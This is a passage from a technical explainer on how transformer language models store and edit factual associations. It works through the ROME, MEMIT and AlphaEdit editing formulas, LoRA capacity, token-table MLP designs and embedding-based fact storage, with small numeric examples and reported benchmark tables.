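Removing these directions hurt arithmetic even more than factual recall, so they aren't specific to facts. In one problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before until the last step, where it wrote that 20 + 80 + 160 = 220 instead of 260. Most factual recall survived, so other directions in these layers or other parts of the network must support it.

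Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78 per cent relative to the original model on companies' chief executives, but barely changed on countries' largest cities. The ordering by frequency is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

LASER had the opposite effect, improving accuracy most on rare facts. This may be because the two methods remove different directions, and because the researchers chose their edits for different purposes. Sharma and colleagues kept whichever cut gave the most correct answers, whereas Merullo and colleagues looked for the edit that best suppressed memorised text. When they tuned an ordinary rank cut for that purpose, it reduced recitation from 99.9 to 3.0 per cent on training text and to 17.5 per cent on historical quotations, compared with 3.4 and 16.1 per cent for the curvature edit. Cutting small singular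 values can therefore either erase memorised material or uncover it, depending on the layer and the size of the cut.

### Writing one fact with a rank-one change

ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, adds a direction to W, the down-projection of one MLP layer, and changes no other weights. The key k is the vector of hidden activations at the subject's last token. ROME optimises the value vector v so that the model gives the new answer when the layer outputs v.

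The edited matrix Ŵ has to map k to v while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible. If the columns of K are other keys and the columns of V are their values, the task is to

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk = v

Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, a set of course notes, give the solution, which one can derive in three steps:

1. Treat the original W as the best fit to the existing pairs. The derivative of the squared error is then zero, so (WK − V)Kᵀ = 0.
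2. For Ŵ, the constraint adds a term with an unknown vector Λ (a Lagrange multiplier), so (ŴK − V)Kᵀ = Λkᵀ.
3. Subtract the first equation from the second and write C for KKᵀ. This gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ.

Multiplying by the inverse of C gives

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The change is the outer product of Λ and C⁻¹k, so it has rank one. The condition Ŵk = v then fixes Λ:

Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

For a two-dimensional example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged. The edited matrix should map the key (1, 0) to (0, 1). The original output is (1, 0), so Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The change is the outer product of (−1, 1) and (1, 0), which has the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to the identity gives the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

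| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), orthogonal to it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), partly overlapping | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The orthogonal key keeps its output because its dot product with (1, 0) is zero. The overlapping key's output unintentionally changes by 0.6 times Λ. The edit also lowers the rank of the matrix from two to one, since both coordinate keys now return (0, 1). Writing a fact therefore doesn't have to increase the rank.

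The matrix C matters when keys are correlated. Suppose the existing keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so that C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the edit targets k = (1, 0). After scaling, C⁻¹k is (1, −0.5) instead of (1, 0). The output for (1, 1) now changes by half of Λ instead of all of it, while the output for (0, 1) changes by minus half of Λ instead of staying fixed. The total squared change in these two outputs falls by half. ROME thus makes the edit while keeping the total squared error over the existing keys as small as possible.

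### Writing many facts

MEMIT, a successor to ROME, writes many facts in one calculation and divides the change among several layers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, give the formula for a single layer. Let K₁ and V₁ contain the keys and values of the new facts, and K₀ the keys of existing ones. MEMIT looks for a change Δ that makes the squared error on the new facts plus the squared change on the existing ones as small as possible. The solution is

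Δ = (V₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The first factor is the current weights' error on the new facts. The rank of Δ is at most the number of new facts, so a batch of 100 facts needs a change of rank at most 100. Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't require an exact match, so it can leave a small error on a new fact if correcting it would disturb many old ones.

AlphaEdit, published in 2025, adds a stricter protection for existing keys. It uses a projection matrix P that maps all of them to zero, and changes the weights by ΔP instead of Δ. For the existing keys we then have

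(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

so their outputs stay exactly the same. The change is confined to the null space of the existing keys, which is the set of directions orthogonal to all of them.

Suppose W is again the identity, (0, 1) is the only existing key, and the new fact has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (0, 1). P keeps the first coordinate and deletes the second, so the edit can use only the 0.6. The output has to change by (0, 1) − (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.6, 0.2). Dividing this by 0.6 gives the first column of the change to W, which is about (−1, 0.33). The second column is zero. The new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (0.33, 1), and it maps both (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) to (0, 1). If the new key's first coordinate were only 0.01, we would divide by 0.01 instead, and the edit could become very large. If that coordinate were 0, no edit of this kind would work.

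The room for such edits depends on the rank of the hidden activations H. If ordinary text gave H its full rank m, the null space would contain only the zero vector. In practice, AlphaEdit also treats directions as free if existing keys barely use them. Jha and Reagen found that the effective rank of H was well below m in their models, which suggests there are many such directions. But Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that a direction ordinary text rarely uses may still matter for a rare fact.

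Liu and colleagues compared the methods after many successive edits to facts from CounterFact. The paper's captions give a total of 1,000 edits, but its text describes 1,000 rounds, which would mean 100,000 edits for the methods that write 100 facts per round. ROME wrote one fact at a time. In the table, "edit succeeds" and "reworded prompt" measure how often the model prefers the new answer, and "other facts" measures how often it still gets related facts right.

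| Model and method | Edit succeeds | Reworded prompt | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 6.7 | 10.0 | 90.0 |
| ROME | 75.1 | 70.6 | 45.2 |
| MEMIT | 94.3 | 90.3 | 70.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.6 | 91.8 | 77.2 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 14.8 | 17.4 | 83.9 |
| ROME | 71.4 | 65.2 | 50.6 |
| MEMIT | 99.2 | 95.3 | 70.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 95.5 | 78.6 |

After the accumulated edits, ROME's three scores in GPT-2 XL were 52.9, 51.7 and 52.4. CounterFact's scoring compares the new answer with the original one, so choosing at random would score about 50 on each. ROME succeeded in 96 to 100 per cent of single edits in the tests described earlier, so the accumulated edits have clearly damaged the model. On a second set of questions, Llama 3's score on unrelated facts fell from 32.0 before the edits to 0.2 after ROME, but stayed near 33 with MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

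ROME's formula may explain why the effects of edits build up. Each edit adds an unwanted vector to the output for every key that overlaps with C⁻¹k. If these vectors have similar lengths and random directions, 1,000 edits disturb the output for an unrelated key about 32 times as much as one edit does. If they tend to point the same way, the factor is closer to 1,000. A later edit can also disturb an earlier one, because C describes keys from ordinary text and doesn't specially protect facts that ROME has just written. However, the comparison with MEMIT and AlphaEdit doesn't isolate the effect of the formula, because those methods also had the advantage of fitting 100 facts jointly.

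Even AlphaEdit made both models lose some related facts. Liu and colleagues also added small random changes to the prompts' embeddings and compared the final hidden states before and after editing. For AlphaEdit, the cosine similarity was 0.68 in GPT-2 XL, 0.83 in Llama 3 and 0.87 in GPT-J, where 1 would mean no change. The null space protects only the keys that the researchers sampled, and the altered prompts may produce other keys.

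### Low-rank changes learned in training

ROME calculates its change from a formula, whereas low-rank adaptation (LoRA) learns its change by gradient descent. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W, trains two narrow matrices B and A, and adds their product BA to W. The narrow side of each matrix has length r, so BA has rank at most r. B and A together have r(d + m) trainable weights, while full fine-tuning can change all dm weights in W.

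A matrix can store more facts than its rank, so an adapter of rank 16 isn't limited to 16 facts. Applied to all three matrices of one MLP layer in the smallest Llama 3 model, such an adapter has 3 × 16 × (4,096 + 14,336) = 884,736 weights. If each weight could store 2 bits, the figure Allen-Zhu and Li measured for whole models, the adapter could hold about 89,000 facts with a million possible answers each. Full fine-tuning of the same layer trains about 200 times as many weights. By this estimate, both have ample room for a few thousand new facts, but only full fine-tuning has room for millions. The estimate assumes that training can use an adapter's weights as efficiently as a whole model's, which might not be true when the original weights are frozen.

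In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2026), Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues compared low-rank changes to different parts of a transformer. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into a tree of topics and gave topics their own small blocks of extra weights. For each document or question, the model loads only the blocks for the matching topics. For the comparison, they froze a model with 160 million parameters and trained blocks for 256 topics on 275 billion tokens.

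Low-rank changes to the MLP matrices mostly gave better results on knowledge questions than low-rank changes of the same size to the attention matrices. This supports the view that MLP layers are a good place to add facts. But widening the MLP layer with extra neurons did better than every low-rank version at all sizes.

Part of the advantage may be that adding a neuron takes fewer weights than raising the adapter's rank. With d = 512 and m = 2,048, raising the rank by one on all three matrices takes 3 × (512 + 2,048) = 7,680 weights per layer. An extra neuron takes 3 × 512 = 1,536, so five neurons can be added with the same number of weights. Each new neuron can also respond to its own pattern of inputs, whereas an adapter can only change the neurons that already exist.

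Pouransari and colleagues therefore used extra neurons in their larger experiments. With the original weights frozen, loading 18 million weights from a bank of 4.6 billion raised the 160-million-parameter model's average score on knowledge questions from 34.1 to 39.2 per cent. Adding the same number of weights without sorting them by topic raised it to only 34.7 per cent, so most of the gain came from having separate weights for each topic. When they trained the original weights as well, the score rose to 40.3 per cent.

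They also varied the depth of the extra neurons. Placing all of them in the last ten of the model's 35 layers gave 36.8 per cent, the same as spreading them evenly. The first ten layers gave 34.9 and the middle ten 35.4. Causal tracing had pointed to middle layers, but the tasks differ. Here the model has already selected a block that fits the question, so the extra neurons need to do less lookup and can add the answer late. The experiment also tests where best to add facts to a frozen model, not where its original facts are stored.

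### Does a rank-one edit mean a rank-one fact?

A rank-one change can write a fact, but this doesn't show that the model stores each fact as a rank-one piece of a matrix. For any matrix W, any nonzero key k and any value v, some rank-one change makes W return v for k, even if W is random and holds no facts. We learn from ROME's success only that the rest of the network turns v into the right answer, which concerns how later layers read the residual stream.

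The difference between two matrices also reveals little about how either one is built. In the two-dimensional example, the change removes the outer product of (1, 0) with itself and adds the outer product of (0, 1) and (1, 0). This need not mean that one stored fact was swapped for another, because the original identity matrix is equally the sum of each vector's outer product with itself for any other pair of perpendicular unit vectors, such as (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The edit singles out (1, 0) only because we chose it as the key.

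ROME's edits can fail when the sentence is reversed, as with Canada's capital, whereas replacing a fact stored as a separate piece of this kind should change it in every context. Edits also work in layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact, so the edited piece may not be the one the model originally used. The removal experiments don't identify such pieces either, because singular directions and curvature directions describe the whole matrix and may not correspond to individual facts.

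Ordinary training gives a more direct reason for doubt. A gradient step on the down-projection adds an outer product for every token position, an identity that Irie and colleagues restate. A model trained on 1,000 differently worded sentences about Paris gets at least 1,000 such additions in each MLP layer, with keys that vary with the wording. Their sum could be close to rank one if the keys and error signals were nearly the same each time, or it could have a rank in the hundreds. ROME instead writes its association with one key in one layer, so its edit shows that a low-rank change can be enough to alter an answer, but not what rank of change the model used to learn the fact.

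## Do the facts sit in the up-projection, the gate or the down-projection?

ROME and its successors write new facts into the down-projection, whereas LASER's best rank reductions were mostly in the matrix that receives the layer's input. Neither result shows which matrix holds the facts a model learned in training. A layer recalls that Paris is the capital of France because the input for France activates certain neurons, and the output of those neurons leads the model to Paris. Changing either step changes the answer. Whether a matrix "stores" the fact therefore depends on the test, and no test so far has singled out one matrix.

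### Why ablation cannot settle it

Ablation means damaging part of a network to see what stops working. Suppose someone shuffles the rows of the up-projection, so that each neuron keeps its value but gets another neuron's key. Recall would collapse, which looks like evidence that the facts were in the up-projection. But shuffling the columns of the down-projection does the same damage. Let P be a matrix that reorders the neurons. The nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, so it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it:

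W_down σ(P W_up x) = (W_down P) σ(W_up x)

The left side is a layer with shuffled keys, and the right side is a layer with the original keys and shuffled values. They give the same output for every input, so no measurement of recall can tell them apart. (If the neurons have biases, these have to move with the keys.)

For example, take a layer with two neurons. One has a key that matches France and the value Paris, and the other has a key that matches Japan and the value Tokyo.

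| Change | Answer for France | Answer for Japan |
|---|---|---|
| None | Paris | Tokyo |
| Swap the keys | Tokyo | Paris |
| Swap the values | Tokyo | Paris |
| Swap both | Paris | Tokyo |

The last row has two altered matrices and no errors, because each key is still paired with its value.

Deleting weights has the same problem, as the toy neuron for Michael Jordan showed. In a gated layer without biases, zeroing a neuron's gate row also removes the neuron's whole contribution. Shuffling only the gate's rows mismatches them with the other two matrices, and reordering those two together while leaving the gate alone can have exactly the same effect.

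The size of the weights is no better a guide. Multiplying a gated neuron's up-projection row by 10 and dividing its value by 10 leaves the layer's output unchanged, but adding noise of a fixed size to each matrix would then do less damage than before in the up-projection and more in the down-projection. The curvature edit to OLMo's gate and up-projection is also inconclusive. It made the model forget some facts, but it would have done so even if those matrices only supplied the keys to facts held elsewhere.

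### Two tests that treat the matrices differently

One test is to change a single fact, keep the others fixed, and ask which matrix has to change. Another is to replace all of the layer's facts and ask which matrices could stay the same.

To apply the single-fact test, suppose the France neuron also responds to the Louvre, since both lead to Paris, and we want to change France's capital to Tokyo. We can edit the down-projection by replacing the neuron's value with Tokyo, but this moves the Louvre to Tokyo too. Or we can edit the up-projection so that France activates the Tokyo neuron instead, which leaves the Louvre in Paris. Each edit is a rank-one change to one matrix. If Paris had changed its name, editing the value would be better, because every fact about Paris should then change.

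Real gated layers also allow either edit. Let s be the vector of gate activations at the input x. The layer's output is

W_down diag(s) W_up x

which is linear in W_up as long as the gate stays fixed. To change this output by a vector t, we can add the rank-one matrix a xᵀ / (x · x) to W_up, where a is any solution of

W_down diag(s) a = t

This is d equations with m unknowns. It has a solution for every t if W_down diag(s) has rank d, which we would normally expect when m is 3.5 times d and the gate uses Swish, whose output is almost never exactly zero. So neither matrix has to be the one that changes, and the test has to compare the side effects of editing each. The edit to W_up changes the output for another input x′ in proportion to x · x′, the overlap between the two inputs, and the change also depends on which gates are open at x′. A plain rank-one edit to W_down changes that output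 in proportion to the overlap between the two vectors of hidden activations.

The test with a new set of facts is better at showing that a matrix doesn't store the facts than that it does. If we can draw a matrix at random before choosing the facts, it can't contain any information about them, so the remaining weights must contain all of it. But even when only one matrix depends on the facts, we may need the others to read them. In the two-neuron layer, the down-projection contains Paris and Tokyo, and we can't tell which country goes with which city without the keys.

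In constructed layers, any of the three matrices can be random. Nichani and colleagues and Garcia and colleagues start from random keys and put the facts in the down-projection. Dugan and colleagues put the facts in the up-projection, with a random gate and a random decoder in the down-projection. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses both the up-projection and the down-projection, and gives every pair of a subject and an answer three neurons of its own. The layer can then recover the subject, the relation or the answer from the other two. But it needs 30,000 neurons for 100 subjects and 100 answers, because its embeddings are perpendicular and no two pairs share a neuron.

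These results concern what is possible. In ordinary training, all three matrices come to depend on the facts to some extent, because the gradient for W_down contains the error in the model's answer and the gradient for W_up contains the same error passed back through W_down. Applying this test to a language model would require freezing one matrix at random values from the start of training and comparing how many facts the model learns.

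### Why editing methods choose the down-projection

Most editing methods change only W_down, so their success can't show whether changing W_up would have worked as well. ROME computes the key for an edit by averaging the hidden activations from several texts that end with the subject, according to *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024).

In these methods a key is the whole vector of hidden activations, not a row of W_up as in Geva and colleagues' work, so there can be far more than m keys. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) applies this to gated layers, where the gate and the up-projection compute the key together and W_down is the memory. Liu and colleagues likewise treat W_down as the only matrix that maps keys to values. *ManiEdit* (2026), a method for writing longer passages into a model,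 also changes W_down and takes its keys from the hidden activations.

Treating W_down as the memory is an assumption of methods like ROME, and their results don't test it. The assumption is convenient because the layer's output is linear in W_down, which allows a formula like ROME's. One could equally call W_up a linear memory, whose keys are the layer's inputs and whose values are the m scores W_up should produce.

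### Tuning only the keys or only the values

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Study on Updating Key-Value Memories in Transformer Feed-forward Layers*, compared editing W_up with editing W_down, which editing methods don't do. They edited facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by changing one of the two matrices in selected layers and freezing everything else. Both models have ungated layers, so the output isn't linear in W_up and ROME's formula doesn't apply to it. To treat the matrices alike, they trained each by gradient descent with the same settings.

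The edits came from CounterFact and from zsRE, a set of factual questions. Every combination produced the new answer in at least 98.5 per cent of cases. The table shows how well each edit carried over to reworded prompts and how well it preserved other facts (higher is better for both).

| Model and edits | Reworded prompts, W_up | Reworded prompts, W_down | Other facts, W_up | Other facts, W_down |
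|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, one CounterFact edit | 83.8 | 71.0 | 66.2 | 68.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, ten CounterFact edits | 57.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 66.7 |
| GPT-J, one CounterFact edit | 98.4 | 98.2 | 28.9 | 6.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, one zsRE edit | 69.9 | 57.9 | 24.8 | 24.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, ten zsRE edits | 96.9 | 98.1 | 27.8 | 19.4 |
| GPT-J, one zsRE edit | 69.2 | 56.3 | 24.6 | 21.8 |

Editing W_up did better in ten of the twelve comparisons. This fits the Louvre example, in which changing a value affects every subject that uses it and changing a key does not.

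But both kinds of edit were crude. After a single CounterFact edit to W_up, GPT-J preferred the new answer for about seven in ten related subjects whose answers should not have changed. ROME preserved more related facts in the same model even after a long series of edits. The comparison therefore shows which matrix plain gradient descent damages less, and the ranking might change with a better method.

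The shared learning rate may also favour one of the two matrices. Qiu and colleagues used Adam, a training method whose steps are roughly the same size whether the gradient is large or small. In GPT-J, a step of that size can change the layer's output much more when applied to one matrix than to the other, depending on how large their weights are. The relative size of those weights is partly arbitrary, as the rescaling example showed. Trying several learning rates for each matrix would have helped to rule this out.

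Qiu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which has gated layers, by adding low-rank adapters (LoRA) to one MLP matrix at a time. The three matrices have the same number of weights, so the adapters were equally large. In one experiment, they trained the model to follow instructions and tested it on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. In the other, they trained and tested it on the same six tasks.

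| Adapter added to | Six tasks, rank 8 | Six tasks, rank 16 | MMLU, rank 8 | MMLU, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 68.1 | 67.0 | 46.8 | 46.9 |
| Up-projection | 68.3 | 68.2 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Down-projection | 63.0 | 59.8 | 46.3 | 46.8 |
| Attention (queries and values) | 59.6 | 62.9 | 46.8 | 46.9 |

Adapting the gate worked about as well as adapting the up-projection, and both clearly beat adapting the down-projection on the six tasks. This was still true when Qiu and colleagues stored the model's weights in 4 bits, and when they adapted attention as well. The six tasks involve reading comprehension, sorting news articles and judging whether one sentence follows from another, so they hardly test whether a model learns new facts. On MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, the gap was at most 0.7 points.

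The averages are also noisy. Doubling the adapter's rank lowered the down-projection's average by about 3 points. One task accounts for roughly four-fifths of the difference between the up-projection and the down-projection at rank 8, but almost none of it at rank 16.

Qiu and colleagues interpret the values as the knowledge and the keys as controlling its use, and they don't conclude that the up-projection stores facts. In their view, changing the control works better than changing the knowledge. Their experiments don't test this division, but they do show that one can install a new answer through either matrix, much as Hase and colleagues could in most of the layers they tested.

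### Replacing the up-projection with a table

A more radical experiment removes the up-projection altogether. Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, replaced it with a table that contains one trained vector of width m for each token in the vocabulary. At a position where the current token is t, the layer computes

y = W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ U[t])

where U[t] is the table's entry for t. The gate still responds to the context through x, but the other factor is the same whenever the token occurs. Each layer with a table has its own.

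The table also lets the rank of the scores exceed d, the limit for an ordinary up-projection, because its vectors can span all m dimensions of the hidden space. Sadhukhan and colleagues found that the vectors of different tokens were close to perpendicular, and closer to it than the outputs of an ordinary up-projection.

They trained models with about 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens and averaged each model's accuracy over eight multiple-choice tests of common sense and general knowledge.

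| Design | Total parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gated layers | 0.37 billion | 49.72 |
| Table instead of the up-projection, a third of layers | 1.14 billion | 50.90 |
| Table instead of the gate, a third of layers | 1.14 billion | 49.10 |
| Table added to the up-projection's output, a third of layers | 1.21 billion | 50.60 |
| Token-assigned experts, a third of layers | 1.22 billion | 50.58 |
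| Table instead of the up-projection, half of layers | 1.85 billion | 54.20 |
| Table instead of the up-projection, all layers but the first | 3.25 billion | 53.43 |

Replacing the up-projection in a third of the layers raised accuracy by 1.2 points and slightly reduced the computation per token, but it also roughly tripled the total parameters. The fairest comparison is with the token-assigned expert model, in which each token always uses the same one of 16 separate MLPs. That model had slightly more parameters than the one with replaced up-projections and scored only 0.3 points lower. Most of the gain may therefore come from extra weights tied to particular tokens, wherever in the layer those weights are.

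At the 1-billion scale, after training on a trillion tokens, the table raised the average score from 55.8 to 56.6 and the total parameter count from 1.5 to 6.75 billion. After a further 100 billion tokens, the STEM model scored 32.4 on MMLU, compared with 29.9 for the ordinary model. Both scores are low, since guessing among MMLU's four options would give 25.

Parameter count can't explain why a table in place of the gate did worse than one in place of the up-projection, since those two models were the same size. The nonlinearity is a likelier cause. If the gate for token t is a fixed vector c, the layer computes

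W_down diag(c) W_up x

which is linear in x. At the word "Jordan", such a layer could still react to "Michael" in the context, because the token itself is already known. But it couldn't detect a combination of two features of the context. With the table in place of the up-projection, the gate's nonlinearity still acts on x. Sadhukhan and colleagues similarly explain that the gate needs the context to select the right information. The result is thus about which factor has to see the context, and doesn't locate facts in either matrix.

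The individual tests don't point clearly to the up-projection either. Sadhukhan and colleagues treat ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, two sets of science questions, as the most knowledge-intensive. The version with a table in place of the gate scored higher on both, with 34.1 against 32.7 on ARC-Challenge and 36.9 against 33.0 on OpenBookQA. It scored much lower on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, with 54.6 against 63.0.

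### Turning Madrid into Berlin

Sadhukhan and colleagues also edited the table's vectors. They gave a STEM model the prompt "The capital of Spain is" and, in every layer with a table, replaced Spain's vector with Germany's. The most likely next word changed from Madrid to Berlin, although the text of the prompt stayed the same. In a longer example, the model wrote a paragraph about Berlin.

The method can also swap names with different numbers of tokens, for instance by repeating some vectors or using the average of the new name's vectors. Replacing "United States of America" with the Czech Republic produced a description of Prague, and replacing "United States" with California produced one of Sacramento. These individual examples don't establish how often such swaps succeed.

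Germany's vector can be read as containing the fact about Berlin, or as only an address that identifies the country to the rest of the layer, where W_down supplies the capital. Sadhukhan and colleagues call the vectors "address vectors", but also say that such swaps show how much factual knowledge the vectors hold.

The swap would look the same either way. Suppose there are two neurons, both with open gates. One could fix W_down in advance, with the columns Berlin and Madrid, and then choose (1, 0) as Germany's vector and (0, 1) as Spain's to match the facts. Or one could fix the vectors in advance as (1, 1) for Germany and (1, −1) for Spain, and then choose the columns of W_down to match the facts:

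(Berlin + Madrid) / 2 and (Berlin − Madrid) / 2

Germany's vector then gives the sum of the two columns, which is Berlin, and Spain's gives their difference, which is Madrid. Replacing Spain's vector with Germany's produces Berlin in both designs, but the vectors depend on which city is the capital of which country only in the first design.

The demonstrations slightly favour the address reading. The swap made the model behave as if it had read a different country's name, so it replaced everything about Spain at once. Typing "Germany" into the prompt has the same effect, which doesn't prove that the word's input embedding contains Berlin. The swap also doesn't pass the single-fact test, which requires changing the capital without changing other facts, such as the official language.

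The other reading also has some support, because a vocabulary contains far more tokens than a layer has neurons, so W_down can't reserve a column for each country. Germany's vector has to specify a mixture of shared columns, and this mixture could itself encode much of what the layer adds about Germany. But W_down could also store many facts in superposition, with the token vectors as keys. These vectors are nearly perpendicular, which would keep interference low but could equally reflect differences in content.

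For many names, the table can't hold the whole fact. "Jordan" has the same vector in the basketball player's name and in the river's, so the gate has to use the context to tell them apart. To test more generally whether the vectors hold content or only serve as addresses, one could freeze the table at random values and train the rest of the model. If recall stayed as good, the vectors would only need to serve as addresses. If it fell sharply, the learned vectors probably held some of the content.

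### The strongest case for the up-projection

The down-projection can only use differences that the earlier matrices pass on. If the gate and the up-projection give two athletes the same hidden activations, every W_down gives them the same output. Random keys seldom give two different inputs identical activations, but the activations can be too close together to be useful.

Suppose the inputs for two athletes have length 1 and a dot product of 0.9. With a random gate and up-projection and no activation function, as in Garcia and colleagues' construction, the hidden activations have a similarity of about 0.9², or 0.81. If the two correct values are perpendicular, a simple associative memory returns the right value plus 0.81 times the wrong one, leaving a margin of only 0.19. If training reduces the similarity between the hidden activations to 0.1, the margin rises to 0.9.

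The down-projection can correct for some of this overlap. It can return exactly the right value for each athlete by amplifying the difference between the two sets of hidden activations about 2.3 times. But this also amplifies noise in that direction, and the down-projection can't remove all the overlaps once there are many more facts than neurons.

Garcia and colleagues quantify the cost for their construction. Let E be the largest sum of squared similarities between one stored key and all the others, measured in the hidden activations. They define crowding as

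√E / √(F/m)

where F is the number of facts and √(F/m) is the typical value of √E for random inputs. The number of weights the construction needs is proportional to the square of the crowding, if everything else stays the same. Keys that are twice as crowded therefore require four times as many weights.

In Dugan and colleagues' two-stage construction, training only the first stage (the gate, the up-projection and part of the down-projection) raised capacity about threefold, and training only the second (the rest of the down-projection) raised it about fourfold.

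A layer that holds many facts needs good keys, but the keys don't necessarily contain the facts. One could train the gate and the up-projection to separate 1,500 athletes without using any information about their sports, then attach the sports by changing only W_down. The keys would identify the athletes, and W_down would hold the associations with their sports. This is the main weakness of the case for the up-projection. However, an ordinary model learns its keys and values together from the same errors, so its up-projection may hold information about both the athletes' identities and their sports.

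It is clearer that the MLP as a whole holds the facts, at least in a small model designed for the purpose. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, whose frozen MLP already stored the facts, on sentences about books and their authors. A small additional layer of rank 8 could learn the wording. They then changed 10 per cent of the facts by training a new MLP and swapping it in, without adjusting anything else. The combined score for new answers, reworded prompts and unchanged facts was 0.999, compared with 0.550 for AlphaEdit, which edits only W_down. Perplexity on the other words rose by 2 per cent.

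AlphaEdit's task was harder because it had to adjust an existing layer, while the new MLP could learn the whole revised set of facts from scratch. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to rely on a replaceable MLP for its facts when the transformer's design encourages this. Replacing one MLP layer might not work nearly as well in an ordinary model, where attention and embeddings can also store facts.

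## Can a model keep its facts outside the MLP weights?

In an ordinary transformer, the token embeddings or attention weights could also store the association between France and Paris. Engineers can add a separate lookup table for such facts.

### Facts in the subject's embedding

Theories that treat the MLP layer as a key-value memory usually assume that embeddings are random and fixed. The embedding of "France" then only identifies the country, and some later matrix has to link it to Paris. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) instead train the embeddings. They propose that the embedding of "France" is a sum of vectors for its attributes, such as Paris and the French language. The MLP layer then only has to select the attribute that matches the relation, and it needs no information about France.

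Their theorem covers N subjects and R relations. Each relation pairs the subjects one to one with N possible answers, at random, and all relations share the same answers. A one-layer transformer can then answer every question with an embedding width of

d = 6R log₂ N + 1

and an MLP whose width is also proportional to R log N. For 4,096 subjects and two relations, d is 6 × 2 × 12 + 1 = 145. With 16.8 million subjects, which is 4,096 squared, d would rise only to 289.

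### Two relations by hand

Suppose the two relations are "birthplace" and "workplace", and the possible answers are four cities. Each city has a code of two numbers: Paris is (1, 1), Rome is (1, −1), Oslo is (−1, 1) and Cairo is (−1, −1). Anna's birthplace is Rome and her workplace is Oslo. Her embedding contains both codes, followed by a zero:

Anna = (1, −1, −1, 1, 0)

The embedding of "birthplace" is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and the embedding of "workplace" is (0, 0, 0, 0, 2). Attention adds the subject's vector to the relation's, so the MLP receives (1, −1, −1, 1, 1) for a question about Anna's birthplace.

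The MLP has to keep the first code and delete the second. It gives each code a penalty b, which is twice the difference between the code's position (1 or 2) and the last coordinate. It then replaces each number z in the code with

ReLU(z − b) − ReLU(−z − b)

When b is 0, this equals z. When b is 2, both terms are zero, because z is either 1 or −1.

| Question | Penalty on the first code | Penalty on the second code | Sum of what remains | Answer |
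|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's birthplace | 0 | 2 | (1, −1) | Rome |
| Anna's workplace | 2 | 0 | (−1, 1) | Oslo |

To change Anna's birthplace to Cairo, we would change the first two numbers of her embedding to (−1, −1) and leave the MLP alone.

The general construction uses longer codes, so that every wrong answer scores at most three-quarters as high as the right one. Its MLP has two hidden layers, one to compute the penalties and one to apply them, whereas an ordinary MLP layer has a single hidden layer. Ravfogel and colleagues also give a version without an MLP, in which R attention heads select the answer.

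### The size of the embedding table

The MLP can be small because the embedding table is large. Every subject has its own row of about 6R log₂ N numbers, so the table grows in proportion to the number of bits in the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues say the total parameter count is similar to that of earlier constructions. Only the embedding width and the MLP grow logarithmically with the number of subjects, although *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* describes the required model size as growing that slowly. The practical advantage is speed, since looking up one row takes far less computation than multiplying by large weight matrices.

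Embeddings are a poor place to store answers to questions that chain several relations, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?". With 16 relations there are 256 chains of two, and the embedding of x would need a code for each. The paper's alternative construction uses a key-value MLP whose width is proportional to N × R.

Writing out the intermediate answer avoids both problems. Once the model has written the wife's name, it can read who her mother is from the wife's embedding. In experiments with 2,048 subjects, models that wrote out each step were almost always right for chains of up to four relations. Without the steps, accuracy fell sharply as the chains got longer and the number of relations grew.

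### Does training find this solution?

Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with 2 to 16 relations. In a control experiment, they froze the input embeddings at random values and trained everything else. With 16 relations, the models with trained embeddings recalled every fact at d = 128, while those with frozen embeddings needed d = 512.

At d = 128, the MLP has 131,072 weights, and the 16 random one-to-one mappings contain about 692,000 bits. The MLP would have to store 5.3 bits per weight to hold them all. Capacity measurements on trained language models have given about 2 to 4 bits per weight, so much of the information is probably stored outside the MLP.

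They also varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768, with eight relations, and looked for the smallest d that gave 95 per cent accuracy. With trained embeddings, the smallest d grew with the logarithm of N, as the theorem predicts. With frozen embeddings and an MLP of fixed width, it grew in proportion to N. When the MLP's width was 4d, the smallest d grew with the square root of N, as expected if the facts are in the MLP, because the number of MLP weights is then proportional to d².

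Three further tests examined how the trained models work:

- **Linear readout.** For each relation, the researchers fitted a matrix that maps a subject's embedding to the vector of its answer, and tested it on subjects they had not used for fitting. It was almost always right for trained embeddings, provided the model was wide enough, and no better than chance for frozen ones.
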